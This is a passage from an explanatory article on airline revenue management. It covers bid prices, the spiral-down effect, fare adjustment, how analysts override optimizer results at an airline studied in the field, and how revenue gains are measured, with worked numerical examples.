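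Analysts could still read and change a booking limit under virtual nesting, but the limit was harder to interpret. Bucket 7 on the Nice flight might hold a mid-priced ticket to Hong Kong, a cheap one to New York and a fairly expensive one to Frankfurt. An analyst who cut that bucket by five seats to keep out low-fare Frankfurt passengers would also turn away people going to the other two cities. The bucket's contents could also change whenever the system revised its estimate for a flight on the other side of the hub.

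### Bid prices

The displacement costs have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a linear program, a standard method for finding the best plan when the objective and all the limits are simple sums. The program chooses how many tickets of each kind to sell so as to maximize

the sum of (fare × tickets sold) over all journeys and fares

subject to two kinds of limit. Sales of each ticket cannot exceed its average forecast demand, and the passengers on each leg cannot exceed the number of seats.

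Suppose an airline flies from Denver to Chicago and from Chicago to Boston, with 100 seats on each leg. The best plan earns $46,300:

| Journey | Fare | Forecast demand | Seats in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver–Chicago | $250 | 50 | 50 |
| Denver–Chicago | $160 | 60 | 20 |
| Chicago–Boston | $300 | 40 | 40 |
| Chicago–Boston | $200 | 70 | 30 |
| Denver–Boston | $420 | 30 | 30 |

Using these allocations directly would give each kind of ticket its own block of seats and bring back the problem that nesting solved, so the airline uses the shadow prices that the calculation also produces. A leg's shadow price is the extra revenue the plan would yield with one more seat on that leg. An extra seat from Denver to Chicago would go to another $160 passenger, and an extra seat from Chicago to Boston to another $200 passenger, so the two legs' bid prices are $160 and $200. The system sells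 a ticket only if the fare is at least the sum of the bid prices for the legs it uses.

Now a customer offers $340 to fly from Denver to Boston. The fare is above the bid price on either leg, but the two bid prices add up to $360, so the system rejects the request. Accepting it would have cost the airline $20. If the airline assigned a 150-seat plane to the second leg, the forecast demand of 140 would no longer fill it, and that leg's bid price would drop to zero. The same fare would then have to exceed only $160, and the airline would gain $180 by accepting it.

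Bid prices simplified the reservation system's work by replacing each leg's set of nested limits with one number. McGill and van Ryzin consider this the most convincing advantage of bid prices. A bid price can also separate two customers in the same fare class who are paying different amounts, which a booking limit cannot do.

A fixed bid price of $200 lets the system sell any number of $210 tickets, so the airline has to recalculate often or store a table of bid prices for each number of seats remaining. The linear program ignores uncertainty. With 140 expected passengers for 150 seats, it values a seat at zero, although demand on a busy day could easily exceed 150. Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, call this the program's most serious weakness. They also note that in simulations by Elizabeth Williamson at MIT, the simple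 program did better than more sophisticated ones when the airline recalculated frequently.

Even the best possible bid prices sometimes lead an airline to the wrong decision. Talluri and van Ryzin describe two connecting flights with one seat left on each and two chances to sell. On the first chance, there is a 40 percent probability that a connecting passenger offers $500 and a 30 percent probability for each flight that a local passenger offers $250. On the last chance, there is an 80 percent probability that a connecting passenger offers $500. The airline should accept a connecting passenger on the first chance but refuse a local one, since keeping both seats is worth $400 on average. To refuse the locals, each bid price must be above $250, but to accept the connecting passenger, the two must add up to no more than $500. No pair of bid prices meets both conditions, so the airline earns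 at most $400 on average using bid prices, compared with $440 under the best policy. Talluri and van Ryzin also proved that, with the right bid prices, the loss becomes negligible relative to revenue as the number of seats and customers grows.

For an analyst, the change from booking limits to bid prices mattered less than the change from one flight to a network. On a single flight, limits and bid prices are interchangeable, and an analyst could translate one into the other. In Van Ryzin and Talluri's 30-seat example, a table of bid prices closes the $50 class when 22 seats remain and the $75 class when 12 remain, exactly as booking limits would.

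On a network, one flight's data are not enough for such a translation. Suppose the analyst responsible for Chicago–Boston hears of a trade fair and raises the forecast for the $300 fare from 40 to 75. The bid price on that leg rises from $200 to $260. The plan now has room for only 25 connecting passengers, so five seats on the Denver–Chicago flight go to people paying $160 instead. The Denver–Chicago analyst sees more cheap tickets sold, though no forecast for that flight has changed. In a real network with thousands of journeys, tracing the cause could take longer than the time available to correct it.

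The effect of overriding a bid price is also harder to judge. Moving a booking limit by one seat changes sales by at most one seat. But in the original plan, raising the Chicago–Boston bid price by $10 would turn away every $200 customer, and 30 seats could fly empty unless the system recalculated.

### Dynamic programming

A linear program fixes one plan for average demand. Dynamic programming instead works backward from departure and calculates what the remaining seats are worth at every stage, given that the airline will keep making sensible decisions. For a single flight, let V(n, x) be the expected revenue from x seats when n customers are still to come. Then

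V(n, x) = V(n − 1, x) + the average of max(0, fare − bid price)

where the average covers all the fares the next customer might offer, and the bid price is V(n − 1, x) − V(n − 1, x − 1), the value of the seat if the airline keeps it.

If an airline has one seat left and each customer is equally likely to offer $400 or $160, the seat is worth an average of $280 when one more customer is coming. With two to come it is worth $340, because the airline can refuse $160 from the first and still sell to the second. With three it is worth $370. The airline therefore refuses $160 from every customer except the last. If it had two seats left and only one more customer to come, it would sell one at any price.

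This method handles customers who arrive in any order, which Littlewood's rule and EMSR do not. But it becomes unworkable on a network, because the airline would need a separate value for every combination of seats remaining on every flight. Ten flights with 100 seats each have more than 100 billion billion combinations. *Optimization of mixed fare structures* (Fiig, Isler and colleagues, 2010) mentions a compromise that some systems use. A mathematical program estimates how the flights affect one another, and dynamic programming then produces a table of bid prices for each leg separately.

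Belobaba judged in 2008 that the competing network methods earned similar revenue in simulations, and that the data, the accuracy of the forecasts and how well the method worked in realistic conditions mattered more. If so, an analyst who could not follow the mathematics might still do useful work on the forecasts.

### The spiral-down effect

As airlines first used them, all these methods assumed that customers do not switch between fare classes. That assumption leaves the methods open to the spiral-down effect, in which customers who would have paid a higher fare buy a lower one and so distort the next forecast. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analyzed the effect mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

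A hypothetical 100-seat flight has fares of $400 and $160. Sixty customers would pay $400 if they had to, and another sixty will pay only $160. They arrive in random order, and all of them take the $160 ticket while it is on sale. The airline forecasts high-fare demand from the number of $400 tickets it sold on the previous departure, assumes a standard deviation of 12, and applies Littlewood's rule. Its first forecast, 60, is correct.

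| Departure | Forecast of $400 customers | Seats protected | $400 tickets sold | Seats filled | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 42 | 78 | $22,500 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 32 | 88 | $21,800 |
| 3 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 92 | $21,400 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 25 | 95 | $21,200 |
| Eventually | 23 | 26 | 23 | 97 | $21,000 |

On the first departure, the airline offers 37 cheap seats, and about 18 of them go to people who would have paid $400. The airline records only 42 high-fare sales and lowers its forecast to match. It therefore protects fewer seats on the second departure and offers 55 cheap ones, and about 28 of the sixty customers willing to pay $400 buy those instead. High-fare sales fall again, and the airline lowers its next forecast.

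An analyst watching this flight might not notice anything wrong. The forecasts become more accurate with every departure, until the system predicts 23 high-fare sales and the airline makes 23. The plane also gets fuller. Yet the airline would have earned $24,000 by never offering the $160 fare. To make the optimizer withhold that fare, an analyst would have to enter a forecast of 97 high-fare customers when only 60 exist. A forecast adjustment can therefore raise revenue while making the forecast less accurate.

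The decline stops partway in this example, but it doesn't always. In a conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a 100-seat flight with a cheap fare set at 70 percent of the full fare. On average, 50 customers would buy only the cheap ticket, 50 would buy either, and 50 would buy only the expensive one. The airline wrongly believed that it had two separate groups of 75. Littlewood's rule protects 70 seats under that belief, while the best level is 95. When the simulated airline updated its protection level from its own sales, the level sank over hundreds of departures to zero, the worst possible value. With a full fare of $100, protecting 95 seats earns about $9,650 a flight, protecting 70 earns about $9,100, and protecting none earns about $7,100, so the airline would have earned more by keeping its mistaken forecast and ignoring the sales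 data.

The problem became urgent after 2000, when low-cost competitors led the older airlines to drop many of the conditions that had kept business travelers out of cheap classes. Belobaba shows that by May 2004 Alaska Airlines was selling six economy fares between Boston and Seattle, from $374 to $929 round trip. Even the cheapest required only a one-day stay, whereas in 2001 American had required a Saturday night stay.

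Belobaba reported in 2008 that many established airlines had responded by reverting to fixed rules and manual overrides, because their staff had lost faith in forecasts and optimizers built for a different kind of fare. Their distrust was justified, but Belobaba thought the reliance on rules reinforced itself, because people who grew comfortable with rules became less willing to try new models. An analyst can stop a spiral on one flight by closing the cheap class early, but doing this by hand on thousands of flights brings back the problem that led airlines to automate.

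### Fare adjustment

Fiig, then at the airline SAS, and Isler, at Swiss, developed a repair that lets an airline keep its old optimizer. It replaces each fare with the additional revenue the airline earns by opening that class, after subtracting what it loses from customers who buy down. If Q is the total number of tickets sold with a given class as the cheapest one open, and TR is the total revenue, then

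adjusted fare = (TR with the class open − TR with it closed) ÷ (Q with the class open − Q with it closed)

In an example from Fiig and colleagues, an airline sells six fares that differ only in price, so everyone buys the cheapest one available. With only the $1,200 fare open, 31.2 people buy on average and the airline earns about $37,500. Opening the $1,000 fare attracts 10.9 more passengers, but the original 31.2 now also pay $1,000. Revenue rises by only about $4,700, or $428 for each additional passenger. The optimizer should therefore treat the $1,000 ticket as if it were worth $428.

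Fiig and colleagues applied EMSR-b to a 100-seat flight with these fares. The table compares the resulting limits when conditions keep all customers in their own classes with those for unrestricted, adjusted fares.

| Fare | Additional customers | Adjusted fare | Limit with full separation | Limit with no separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 10.9 | $428 | 80 | 65 |
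| $800 | 14.8 | $228 | 65 | 48 |
| $600 | 19.9 | $28 | 46 | 16 |
| $400 | 26.9 | −$172 | 20 | 0 |
| $200 | 36.3 | −$372 | 0 | 0 |

The $400 and $200 classes stay closed even if the plane is half empty, because opening either one would lower total revenue. An airline using traditional revenue management would never keep them closed in that case, because the method assumes any fare is better than an empty seat.

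The method also works on a network. The airline subtracts the loss from buying down and the displacement cost on other legs from the fare, then compares what remains with the bid price. In the example above, buying down reduces the value of every fare except the highest by $572. If the $1,000 ticket were for a connecting journey that also used a seat worth $200 on another flight, its adjusted fare would be $228. If some customers care about the conditions and others look only at the price, the adjusted fare is an average of the full and reduced values, weighted by the number of customers of each kind.

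All of this depends on knowing how many people would pay more if the cheaper class closed, and an airline can observe that only on flights where it did close the class. Belobaba called estimating this number the biggest remaining research problem. An airline that has spiraled into leaving its cheap classes open has very little of this evidence. Fiig and colleagues leave the estimation to other methods, and the revenue gains they report come from simulations.

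Fare adjustment also adds another calculation between the analyst and the decision. Someone who sees a $600 fare and a $50 bid price would expect the system to sell the ticket, but the system rejects the sale because the adjusted fare is $28. An analyst can still correct the result by changing the estimate of how many customers would pay more, but that one estimate may control every fare in a market. If it is too high, the airline turns away people who would never have paid more and flies with empty seats.

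### The methods airlines use

Older methods stayed in use as newer ones spread. In 1998 Talluri and van Ryzin wrote that bid prices were fast becoming the preferred way to control connecting traffic. But in 2005 they found that companies still frequently treated network problems as a collection of separate ones, and that most airline systems for single flights used EMSR or something like it. Belobaba wrote in 2008 that advanced airlines were developing network control once they had mastered control by leg.

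Some network systems still use EMSR. In displacement-adjusted virtual nesting, a network model calculates displacement costs, and EMSR then sets the limit on each bucket. Belobaba's lecture also describes a cheaper hybrid, in which the airline uses ordinary booking limits for local passengers and checks a bid price only when someone requests a connection.

Airlines seldom publish details of their optimizers, so evidence on more recent practice comes from individual companies. The large US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied was still using EMSR-b in 2019, and its code showed that it had done so for more than 25 years. The program optimized each flight separately and did not account for customers who might switch to another departure or airline.

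Airlines can have good reasons to stay with leg-based control. An airline that carries few connecting passengers has little to gain from network control. Even for a hub airline, Belobaba put the additional revenue from network control at 1 to 2 percent, compared with 4 to 6 percent from controlling fare classes and overbooking by leg. A network system also needs forecasts for thousands of journeys that few people take. McGill and van Ryzin point out that past bookings are almost useless for estimating demand for any one of these journeys, although together the journeys bring in a lot of money.

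### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning would remove the separate forecast of how many customers will come. A program tries different decisions, such as opening or closing a fare class at a given stage, observes the revenue that follows, and gradually favors the decisions that earned more. In effect, it learns the values in the dynamic program from experience.

McGill and van Ryzin describe an earlier, simpler version of this idea for seat control. Their 1998 method adjusts protection levels after each departure, without a forecast or an estimate of unconstrained demand. Such a method can use Littlewood's rule. With fares of $400 and $160, the rule implies that high-fare demand should exceed the protection level on 40 percent of flights. The airline can raise the level by 0.6 of a seat after each flight where demand exceeded it, and lower it by 0.4 of a seat after every other flight.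 At the right level, these adjustments cancel out on average.

That works if demand stays the same from flight to flight and customers do not switch classes. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that used an updating rule of this general kind, and its protection level moved to the worst possible value, so learning from experience does not by itself prevent a spiral. A reinforcement learner has an advantage here if it judges its decisions by the revenue of the whole flight rather than the number of high-fare tickets, because it can then learn that closing the cheap class raises revenue. But it has to close the class on enough flights to detect the difference, and some of those experiments will lose money.

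It also needs a lot of flights. Kleywegt and colleagues followed their simulated airline for 2,000 departures. A daily flight would take about five and a half years to reach that number, and demand would change in that time. Published tests of reinforcement learning in seat control have relied mostly on simulated customers, which allow a program to train on any number of departures. Such tests can show that a program can find good policies without a forecast, but not how much revenue it would add at a working airline.

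A reinforcement learner would give analysts fewer inputs to correct. With EMSR-b, an analyst who hears about a trade fair can add ten customers to a forecast and see the limit change by nine seats. A reinforcement learner has no demand forecast to adjust. Unless its designers had included events among its inputs, the analyst could only overrule its decisions, by closing a class or setting a minimum price, and would have to work out the right number of seats without its help.

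## Analysts' work at a European airline that changed its system

An airline that replaces its forecasting and optimization software must also decide which analysts may correct which parts of it. Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar (2020), in *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems*, followed an unnamed airline as it prepared to do this. The airline had practiced revenue management for more than 25 years, and its system controlled ticket sales for more than 6,000 departures a day. Even so, analysts were allowed to change the result of nearly every automated step.

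One of the researchers worked at the airline for three months as an intern, monitoring and adjusting the seat controls for one itinerary, and then spent more than a year in the IT department that was preparing the new system. Another had helped train analysts on the old system for four years. The team interviewed four analysts with 2 to 16 years of experience. Two worked on pricing and forecasting, and two adjusted the optimizer's results. The researchers also studied user guides and internal presentations, and discussed them with the head of revenue management IT.

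These methods gave the researchers a close view of the job, but they did not count overrides or measure revenue with and without them, which takes a live test. Four analysts at one airline may not be typical of the industry, especially as this airline considered itself an industry leader and had invested heavily in research. The researchers also asked the analysts what they expected from their future jobs, so much of the evidence about the new arrangement concerns plans and hopes. The study was submitted in October 2019, before the pandemic disrupted airline forecasts.

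### What the analysts could change

Analysts entered the fares by hand for each fare class and each pair of cities. They looked at competing offers, the airline's schedule and its goals for the market, and worked closely with the local sales department. The optimizer depended on these fares, but entering them was not an override, because no program had proposed any.

A new route has no booking history, so an analyst chose an existing route that seemed similar. The system then made its forecasts from that route's sales until the new one had enough sales of its own.

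Once a forecast existed, analysts could change it for a season, for a single event such as a trade fair, or permanently, for example after a competitor entered the market. They could also change almost everything the system calculated from it:

| What the analyst changed | How | A reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Raise or lower expected demand or cancellations, or change how customers choose between classes | A trade fair or school holiday |
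| Bid price | Multiply it, add to it, or set a minimum or maximum | A systematic error or a sudden change in bookings |
| Adjusted fare | Enter a new value, or a rule that depends on days to departure or number of bookings | An event that changes what people will pay |
| Overbooking limit | Change the settings that balance extra sales against the cost of refusing passengers | Too many passengers refused at the gate |
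| Fare class on one leg | Limit or block it, or confirm people on the waiting list | A canceled flight, or priority for loyal customers |
| Booking history | Exclude past sales from future forecasts | A strike or severe weather |

A small entry in one of these fields could have a large effect. In the earlier network example, the system rejected a $340 fare from Denver to Boston because the bid prices on the two legs, $160 and $200, added up to $360. If an analyst capped the second bid price at $170, the total would fall to $330, and the system would accept that customer and everyone else whose fare was above the new total.

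Analysts at the airline that Schütze and colleagues studied could open a class that the optimizer would otherwise always keep closed, by changing its adjusted fare from negative to positive. In the fare-adjustment example from Fiig and colleagues, the $400 ticket had an adjusted fare of −$172, so its class stayed closed however empty the plane was. If an analyst changed that value to $50, the class would open whenever the bid price fell below $50. This would help on a holiday flight whose passengers would not pay more than $400, but it would lose money on a flight whose passengers would have paid $600.

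When analysts excluded data from past flights, this affected only later departures. Suppose the airline sold 40 high-fare tickets on each of nine past flights and five on a tenth, during a strike. A simple average of all ten gives a forecast of 36.5, and leaving out the strike flight restores it to 40. Deciding what counts as abnormal is hard, because an analyst who removes every bad week will get forecasts that are too high.

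### Raising a forecast and closing a class

The 100-seat flight used to explain Littlewood's rule shows what happens after a forecast adjustment. With fares of $400 and $160 and an average of 40 high-fare customers, the system protects 43 seats and sells up to 57 at the lower fare. An analyst who learns of a trade fair raises the average by 20 percent, to 48, and the optimizer recalculates the protection level with the same standard deviation of 12:

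48 + 0.253 × 12 = 51.0

The analyst gives an opinion about demand, and the optimizer lowers the booking limit on the cheap class from 57 seats to 49.

If the fair raises average demand to 48, and discount customers would take every seat on offer, the adjustment adds about $420 to expected revenue. If demand has not changed, it costs about $370. If these are the only two possibilities, the analyst should make the adjustment when the chance that the fair raises demand is above 47 percent.

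The analyst could reach the same limit by closing the $160 class by hand after the 49th sale, and expected revenue would be identical as long as nothing else changed. But if the airline later assigns a 120-seat plane to the flight, the optimizer with the adjusted forecast still protects 51 seats and now offers 69 at $160. If the class was instead closed by hand at 49 and nobody reopens it, the airline holds 71 seats for an average of 48 high-fare customers and gives up about $1,900 in expected revenue.

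Closing a class by hand is also cruder on a network than raising the forecast. At the airline in the field study, a limit on a leg applied to every itinerary and every country of sale, so it could turn away someone connecting to an expensive long-haul flight along with the local passengers it was meant for. A higher forecast raises the leg's bid price, and the connecting passenger can still book if the fare covers it. Manual closures make more sense when the problem is immediate, such as when a flight is cancelled and stranded passengers need the remaining seats on the next one.

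Manual closures can also distort the system's forecasts. Cranky Flier's *United's Revenue Management Problem*, a 2016 post on an airline industry blog, gives a simplified example with two fares that have the same conditions. On 50 of 100 past flights, the cheaper class was open and nobody bought the expensive ticket. On each of the other 50, where an analyst had probably closed the cheaper class, 20 people bought the expensive one. A system that assumes independent demand averages all 100 flights and forecasts ten high-fare customers for the next flight, half the true number. An analyst who was right to close the cheaper class before therefore has to step in again.

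### Who had the final say

Under the old system, the airline divided its analysts into two departments. Forecast analysts set the fares and corrected the demand forecasts. Control analysts then received the results and could change bid prices, adjusted fares, overbooking limits and the classes on sale.

The new software separated two questions that the old software had answered together. One forecast predicted how many people wanted to travel, and the optimizer used it to calculate bid prices. Another predicted how customers would respond to different fares, and the system used it to calculate adjusted fares. Management hoped that this would make the adjusted fares less erratic and the system easier to understand. The airline reorganized its analysts along the same lines, into market analysts and leg analysts:

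| Task | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Setting fares | Forecast analyst | Market analyst |
| Forecasting the amount of demand | Forecast analyst | Leg analyst |
| Forecasting how customers choose between fares | Forecast analyst | Market analyst |
| Correcting bid prices | Control analyst | Leg analyst |
| Correcting adjusted fares | Control analyst | Market analyst |
| Opening and blocking classes | Control analyst | Leg analyst |

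In the old design, control analysts had the final say, because they could block or open a class after the forecast analysts had finished. In the new design, leg analysts had the final say for the same reason. Market analysts gained influence over adjusted fares, but a leg analyst could still close a class that a market analyst had opened.

Under the old arrangement, control analysts made the final decisions but could not see the detailed forecasts. A control analyst who thought cheap classes were closing too early had to ask a forecast analyst whether the demand estimate was wrong, and forecast analysts did not always know what the optimizer's settings meant. The interviewees found these conversations slow and often laborious. One advantage was that control analysts managed both single legs and whole itineraries, so they could quickly settle conflicts between the two.

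Poor communication could also lead both departments to correct for the same event. On the flight with the trade fair, a forecast analyst raises expected demand to 48, and the limit on discount seats falls from 57 to 49. A control analyst who knows about the fair but not the adjustment lowers the limit by another eight, so the airline now protects 59 seats. Even if both analysts are right about demand, expected revenue is only about $50 higher than if neither had acted, because the second correction cancels most of the gain from the first.

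The new arrangement made this mistake less likely, because the leg analyst controlled both the demand forecast and the classes on sale. Analysts told the researchers that they looked forward to the new arrangement. They believed their knowledge of bookings and bid prices would help them interpret forecasts, and that they could trace errors without asking another department.

But some leg analysts objected that they were responsible for a flight's revenue without controlling the forecast of how customers would choose between fares. If a bid price looked reasonable but too few classes were open, the cause might be an adjusted fare on any of the itineraries using that leg. The leg analyst might have to speak to several market analysts to find it, and each market analyst had to deal with the leg analysts for every flight in an itinerary. Under time pressure, a leg analyst might well find it easier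 to override the result on the leg, though Schütze and colleagues did not record how often this happened. They concluded that the new design needed even more communication to avoid conflicts, but they did not judge which design was better.

### Why analysts could not tell whether an override had helped

The forecasting analysts in the study said they found it hard to judge whether a forecast was correct or how the system would react if they changed it. They also could not know what would have happened without the change. Control analysts compared each leg's bookings and yield with the previous year's, but a difference between two years could come from a competitor, the economy or the weather as easily as from an override.

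The two-fare flight is an example of how little can be learned from final bookings. The table compares the original limit of 57 discount seats with the limit of 49 after the forecast adjustment, assuming that discount customers would have filled all the seats available to them under either limit.

| High-fare customers who want a seat | Revenue with the original limit | Revenue after the override | Effect of the override |
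|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $25,120 | $23,840 | −$1,280 |
| 45 | $26,320 | $25,840 | −$480 |
| 47 | $26,320 | $26,640 | +$320 |
| 55 | $26,320 | $28,240 | +$1,920 |

In the second row, 45 high-fare customers turn up, which is closer to the analyst's forecast of 48 than to the system's 40. The airline sells two more $400 tickets than the original limit would have allowed, but it still loses $480 because it gave up eight discount sales.

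The airline sees only the revenue after the override. To calculate the revenue without it, the airline would have to know how many people wanted a $160 ticket after the class closed. If only 45 people had ever wanted one, neither limit would have affected discount sales, so the override would have made no difference. One flight is also weak evidence of whether the analyst was right to expect higher average demand, because the adjustment of eight customers is smaller than the ordinary variation of 12.

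According to *Airline Revenue Management Analyst*, an unsigned career guide that was online in 2026, analysts can instead use the data after departure to see exactly how opening or closing seats affected a flight. The analysts in the field study have the better argument, because those data show how full the plane was and what passengers paid, but not what the same passengers would have done under a different limit.

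Some airlines made the problem worse by failing to keep records. Bacon, a consultant with 25 years in the industry, wrote in the undated article *How to forecast more accurately* that an analyst's forecast often overwrote the system's, so the airline had no record of the original. Bacon added that some systems let analysts change seat allocations without changing the forecast, which left no record of the demand they had expected. Saving both forecasts would at least let an airline check which was more accurate. Bacon reported that Cardinal Health, a healthcare company, showed its analysts how consistently they overcompensated, and that they then intervened less often and made smaller changes.

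Forecast accuracy is only a partial test, though. In the second row of the table, the more accurate forecast produced less revenue, and an airline caught in a spiral-down can earn more with a forecast that is deliberately too high.

### From setting limits to handling exceptions

The analysts in the field study spent their time correcting a system, whereas earlier staff, such as Delta's in the early 1980s, had often set the booking limits themselves. *Air travel demand and airline seat inventory management* (Belobaba, 1987) describes a trial at Western Airlines in which software set and revised the limits on a sample of flights. Those flights had a lower yield than flights staff managed by hand, but they carried more passengers and earned more in total.

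American's DINAMO optimizer, which was in full use by 1988, changed how analysts found flights to work on. The software identified flights with problems, and the analysts investigated them and recalculated the limits. Their productivity reportedly rose by 30 percent.

By the late 1990s, software could manage bookings on an ordinary flight almost until departure. McCartney (1997), in *Airlines Rely on Technology To Manipulate Fare Structure*, followed American's 5:30 p.m. flight from Chicago to Phoenix, which had 125 coach seats in seven fare classes. Four weeks before one departure, with 69 seats sold, the computer began limiting the cheaper classes. A week later it closed the three cheapest. The day before departure, the flight had 130 bookings, and the computer still offered five more seats at full fare because it forecast ten no-shows. The plane left full and nobody lost a seat. At most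 airlines, however, a person still had to approve changes to the fares themselves.

People could still overrule the software on a large scale. Fitzpatrick (2005), in *Unlocking mystery behind air fares*, reported that America West had offered fewer discount seats for a whole summer than its computer recommended, because the airline expected strong demand. Scott Kirby, who worked at America West at the time, called this "a big risk". Fitzpatrick did not report the outcome.

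Eleven years later Kirby was president of United, where intervention had become routine. Investor slides in United Continental Holdings' *Form 8-K* (2016) stated that analysts managed two-thirds of all "managed flights" by hand, meaning flights where seat limits mattered because the airline closed a fare class at some point. United had a reason to stress its old system's weaknesses, since it was trying to convince investors of the benefits of replacing it, but the slides listed specific causes for the manual work.

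The system, Orion, dated from 1997. It still assumed that demand for each fare was independent of demand for the others, and it made nearly 8 million forecasts a day, almost all of them for less than one passenger. It also kept only two years of full data. When Christmas moved from a Friday in 2015 to a Sunday in 2016, Orion had no data from a comparable year, so analysts had to correct the forecasts. They also could not compare its forecasts with actual bookings. The company praised their efforts but warned that managing flights by hand could introduce bias. It wanted them to concentrate on improving the forecasts.

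The number of analysts at the airline in the field study stayed the same when the system changed. Experts there expected the new software to need fewer corrections eventually, but Schütze and colleagues doubted this. They argued that airlines employ analysts to find flaws in the system, and that the analysts had become very good at it. The researchers had no figures to test either prediction.

Analysts at United were still changing the inputs to its revenue management system after the pandemic forced the airline to turn off some forecasts. A diagram in United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss*, a May 2022 presentation, shows "user adjustments" entering the system alongside booking history, past offers and flight schedules.

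Analysts' skills have changed more clearly than the size of their teams. The career guide describes analysts who start the morning by checking which flights are booking faster or slower than forecast. They use SQL, a language for querying databases, every day, and large airlines increasingly expect them to program in Python or R. According to the guide, reinforcement learning is reducing the need for overrides on routine markets, which leaves analysts with unusual events, new routes and cases the software handles badly. The guide gives no data for this claim. It also says that analysts close cheap fares, which software does automatically at most large airlines.

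## How revenue gains from these systems are measured

An airline that installs a revenue management system knows what it earned, but not what it would have earned without the system. An analyst who overrides such a system has the same problem. The simplest way to estimate the gain is to compare revenue in the year before the change with revenue in the year after.

South African Airways switched from leg-based to network control in 2014. Githiri (2016), in *Performance Measurement of South African Airways Origin-Destination Revenue Management*, reports losses of 1.6 billion rand in 2013/14, 5.6 billion in 2014/15 and 1.5 billion in 2015/16. These changes can't be attributed to the new system alone, because the airline was also facing low-cost rivals at home, Gulf carriers on its long routes, high oil prices and an Ebola outbreak that affected its West African business. If the system were the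 only cause, it would have added 4 billion rand to the airline's annual losses in its first year and reduced them by about as much in its second.

Measures that leave out costs can also change for reasons unrelated to seat control. When a low-cost competitor cuts its fares, an established airline's load factor and revenue per seat can fall even while its seat control improves. Outside factors can also make a system look better than it is. Mak (1992), in *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management*, warned that a rise in revenue does not prove that a system is working properly, because such factors may have caused it. Their influence can easily outweigh an effect of a few percent. The consultancy BCG put the day-to-day variation in performance on a single route at up to 200 percent.

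### The revenue opportunity method

By the early 1990s, American's operations research arm had a way to avoid comparing one year with another. It compared each departure with two imaginary versions of the same departure. In one, the airline sells to everyone who asks until the plane is full. In the other, it knows in advance exactly who will ask for a seat, and accepts the highest fares first. The difference in revenue between the two is the revenue opportunity, and the airline's score is the share of it that the airline captured:

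share captured = (actual revenue − revenue with no control) ÷ (best possible revenue − revenue with no control)

Suppose 40 people want a $400 ticket on a 100-seat flight and 90 want a $150 ticket. Most of the discount customers book early, so without a limit on discount sales, only 20 of the $400 customers would get a seat. The airline actually stopped selling discount tickets after 66.

| | Passengers at $400 | Passengers at $150 | Revenue |
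|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20 | 80 | $20,000 |
| Actual sales | 34 | 66 | $23,500 |
| Best possible | 40 | 60 | $25,000 |

The airline captured $3,500 of the flight's $5,000 opportunity, or 70 percent. That $3,500 is also a 17.5 percent increase over what the flight would have earned with no control.

No airline can expect to capture 100 percent of the revenue opportunity. On the flight used earlier to explain Littlewood's rule, an average of 40 people will pay $400 and any number will pay $160. Revenue averages $16,000 with no seats protected and would average $25,600 with perfect hindsight. Protecting 43 seats earns about $23,750, which is 81 percent of the opportunity. Even with a correct forecast and the best available rule, the airline falls short because nobody can know in advance whether 30 or 50 high-fare customers will turn up on a particular day.

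A flight can also score fairly well despite a mistake. If a trade fair raises average demand to 50 high-fare customers and nobody adjusts the forecast, the flight still scores 79 percent, because the extra demand raises both the airline's actual revenue and the maximum it could have earned. With the right adjustment, the flight would have scored 85 percent. An airline that used scores to find badly handled flights would probably miss this one.

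The share of the revenue opportunity that a system captures depends heavily on how demand compares with the number of seats. Mak simulated a flight with an average demand of 200 passengers and used EMSR-b to set its booking limits. The method captured 52 percent of the opportunity with 150 seats, 34 percent with 170 and 6 percent with 210. With 230 seats, the simulated airline had room for everyone, so there was no opportunity to capture.

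Holm (1995), in *Airline Overbooking Performance Measurement*, reported that Delta and British Airways also used the method to judge their overbooking, but criticized the scores it produced. In one of Holm's examples, two overbooked flights have 100 seats each. The first leaves with 80 passengers and would have carried 60 without overbooking, while the second leaves with 95 and would have carried 90. Both score 50 percent, though the first has 20 empty seats and the second has five. Holm preferred to divide actual revenue by the best possible revenue, which gives these flights 80 and 95 percent if every passenger pays the same fare.

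### American's $1.4 billion

Smith and colleagues estimated that yield management had produced a quantifiable benefit of $1.4 billion for American over three years, and wrote that the airline expected more than $500 million a year to follow. The same group built and sold the models. Its work won the 1991 Franz Edelman Award for applied operations research, but the award page, INFORMS's *American Airlines*, repeats the figure as the airline's own estimate.

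The three years fall soon after American put its DINAMO optimizer into full use, but the $1.4 billion is more than the optimizer added. As a baseline, the group calculated, flight by flight, what American would have earned with no discount controls at all. American had been limiting discount seats since 1977 and overbooking since the 1960s, so the figure includes gains that staff and older software were already achieving.

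Holm cites American's estimate that 15 percent of the seats on sold-out flights would have left empty without overbooking. American had reduced this to 7 percent by 1980 and, with a new model, to 3 percent by 1990, so about two-thirds of the improvement was already in place in 1980. Yet when American valued its overbooking in 1990, it compared itself with an airline that did not overbook. It estimated the possible gain at $250 million and said it had captured 90 percent of that, or $225 million. If the $1.4 billion benefit was spread evenly over three years, $225 million is nearly half of one year's benefit.

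The estimate also includes the analysts' contribution, since any seats they saved by correcting the software raise the total and any they wasted lower it. According to a 1987 *Airline Business* article that Mak quotes, American's controllers were responsible for 38 million seats at a time.

The period covered by the $1.4 billion is unclear. Mak, who cites an earlier version of the paper, gives it as the total for 1986 to 1990. That would average $280 million a year, compared with about $467 million if the period were three years. The shorter period fits better with the expectation of more than $500 million a year in future.

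### Estimating the best possible revenue

The hindsight calculation relies on an estimate of unconstrained demand, which the airline usually takes from the same system it is trying to evaluate.

On the example flight, the airline sold 34 tickets at $400 and turned away six more customers. If the system estimates that it turned away only two, the best possible revenue appears to be $24,000 instead of $25,000, and the score rises from 70 to 88 percent. If it estimates 12, the score falls to 54 percent. Underestimating high-fare demand therefore raises a system's score, even though it also leads the system to protect too few seats.

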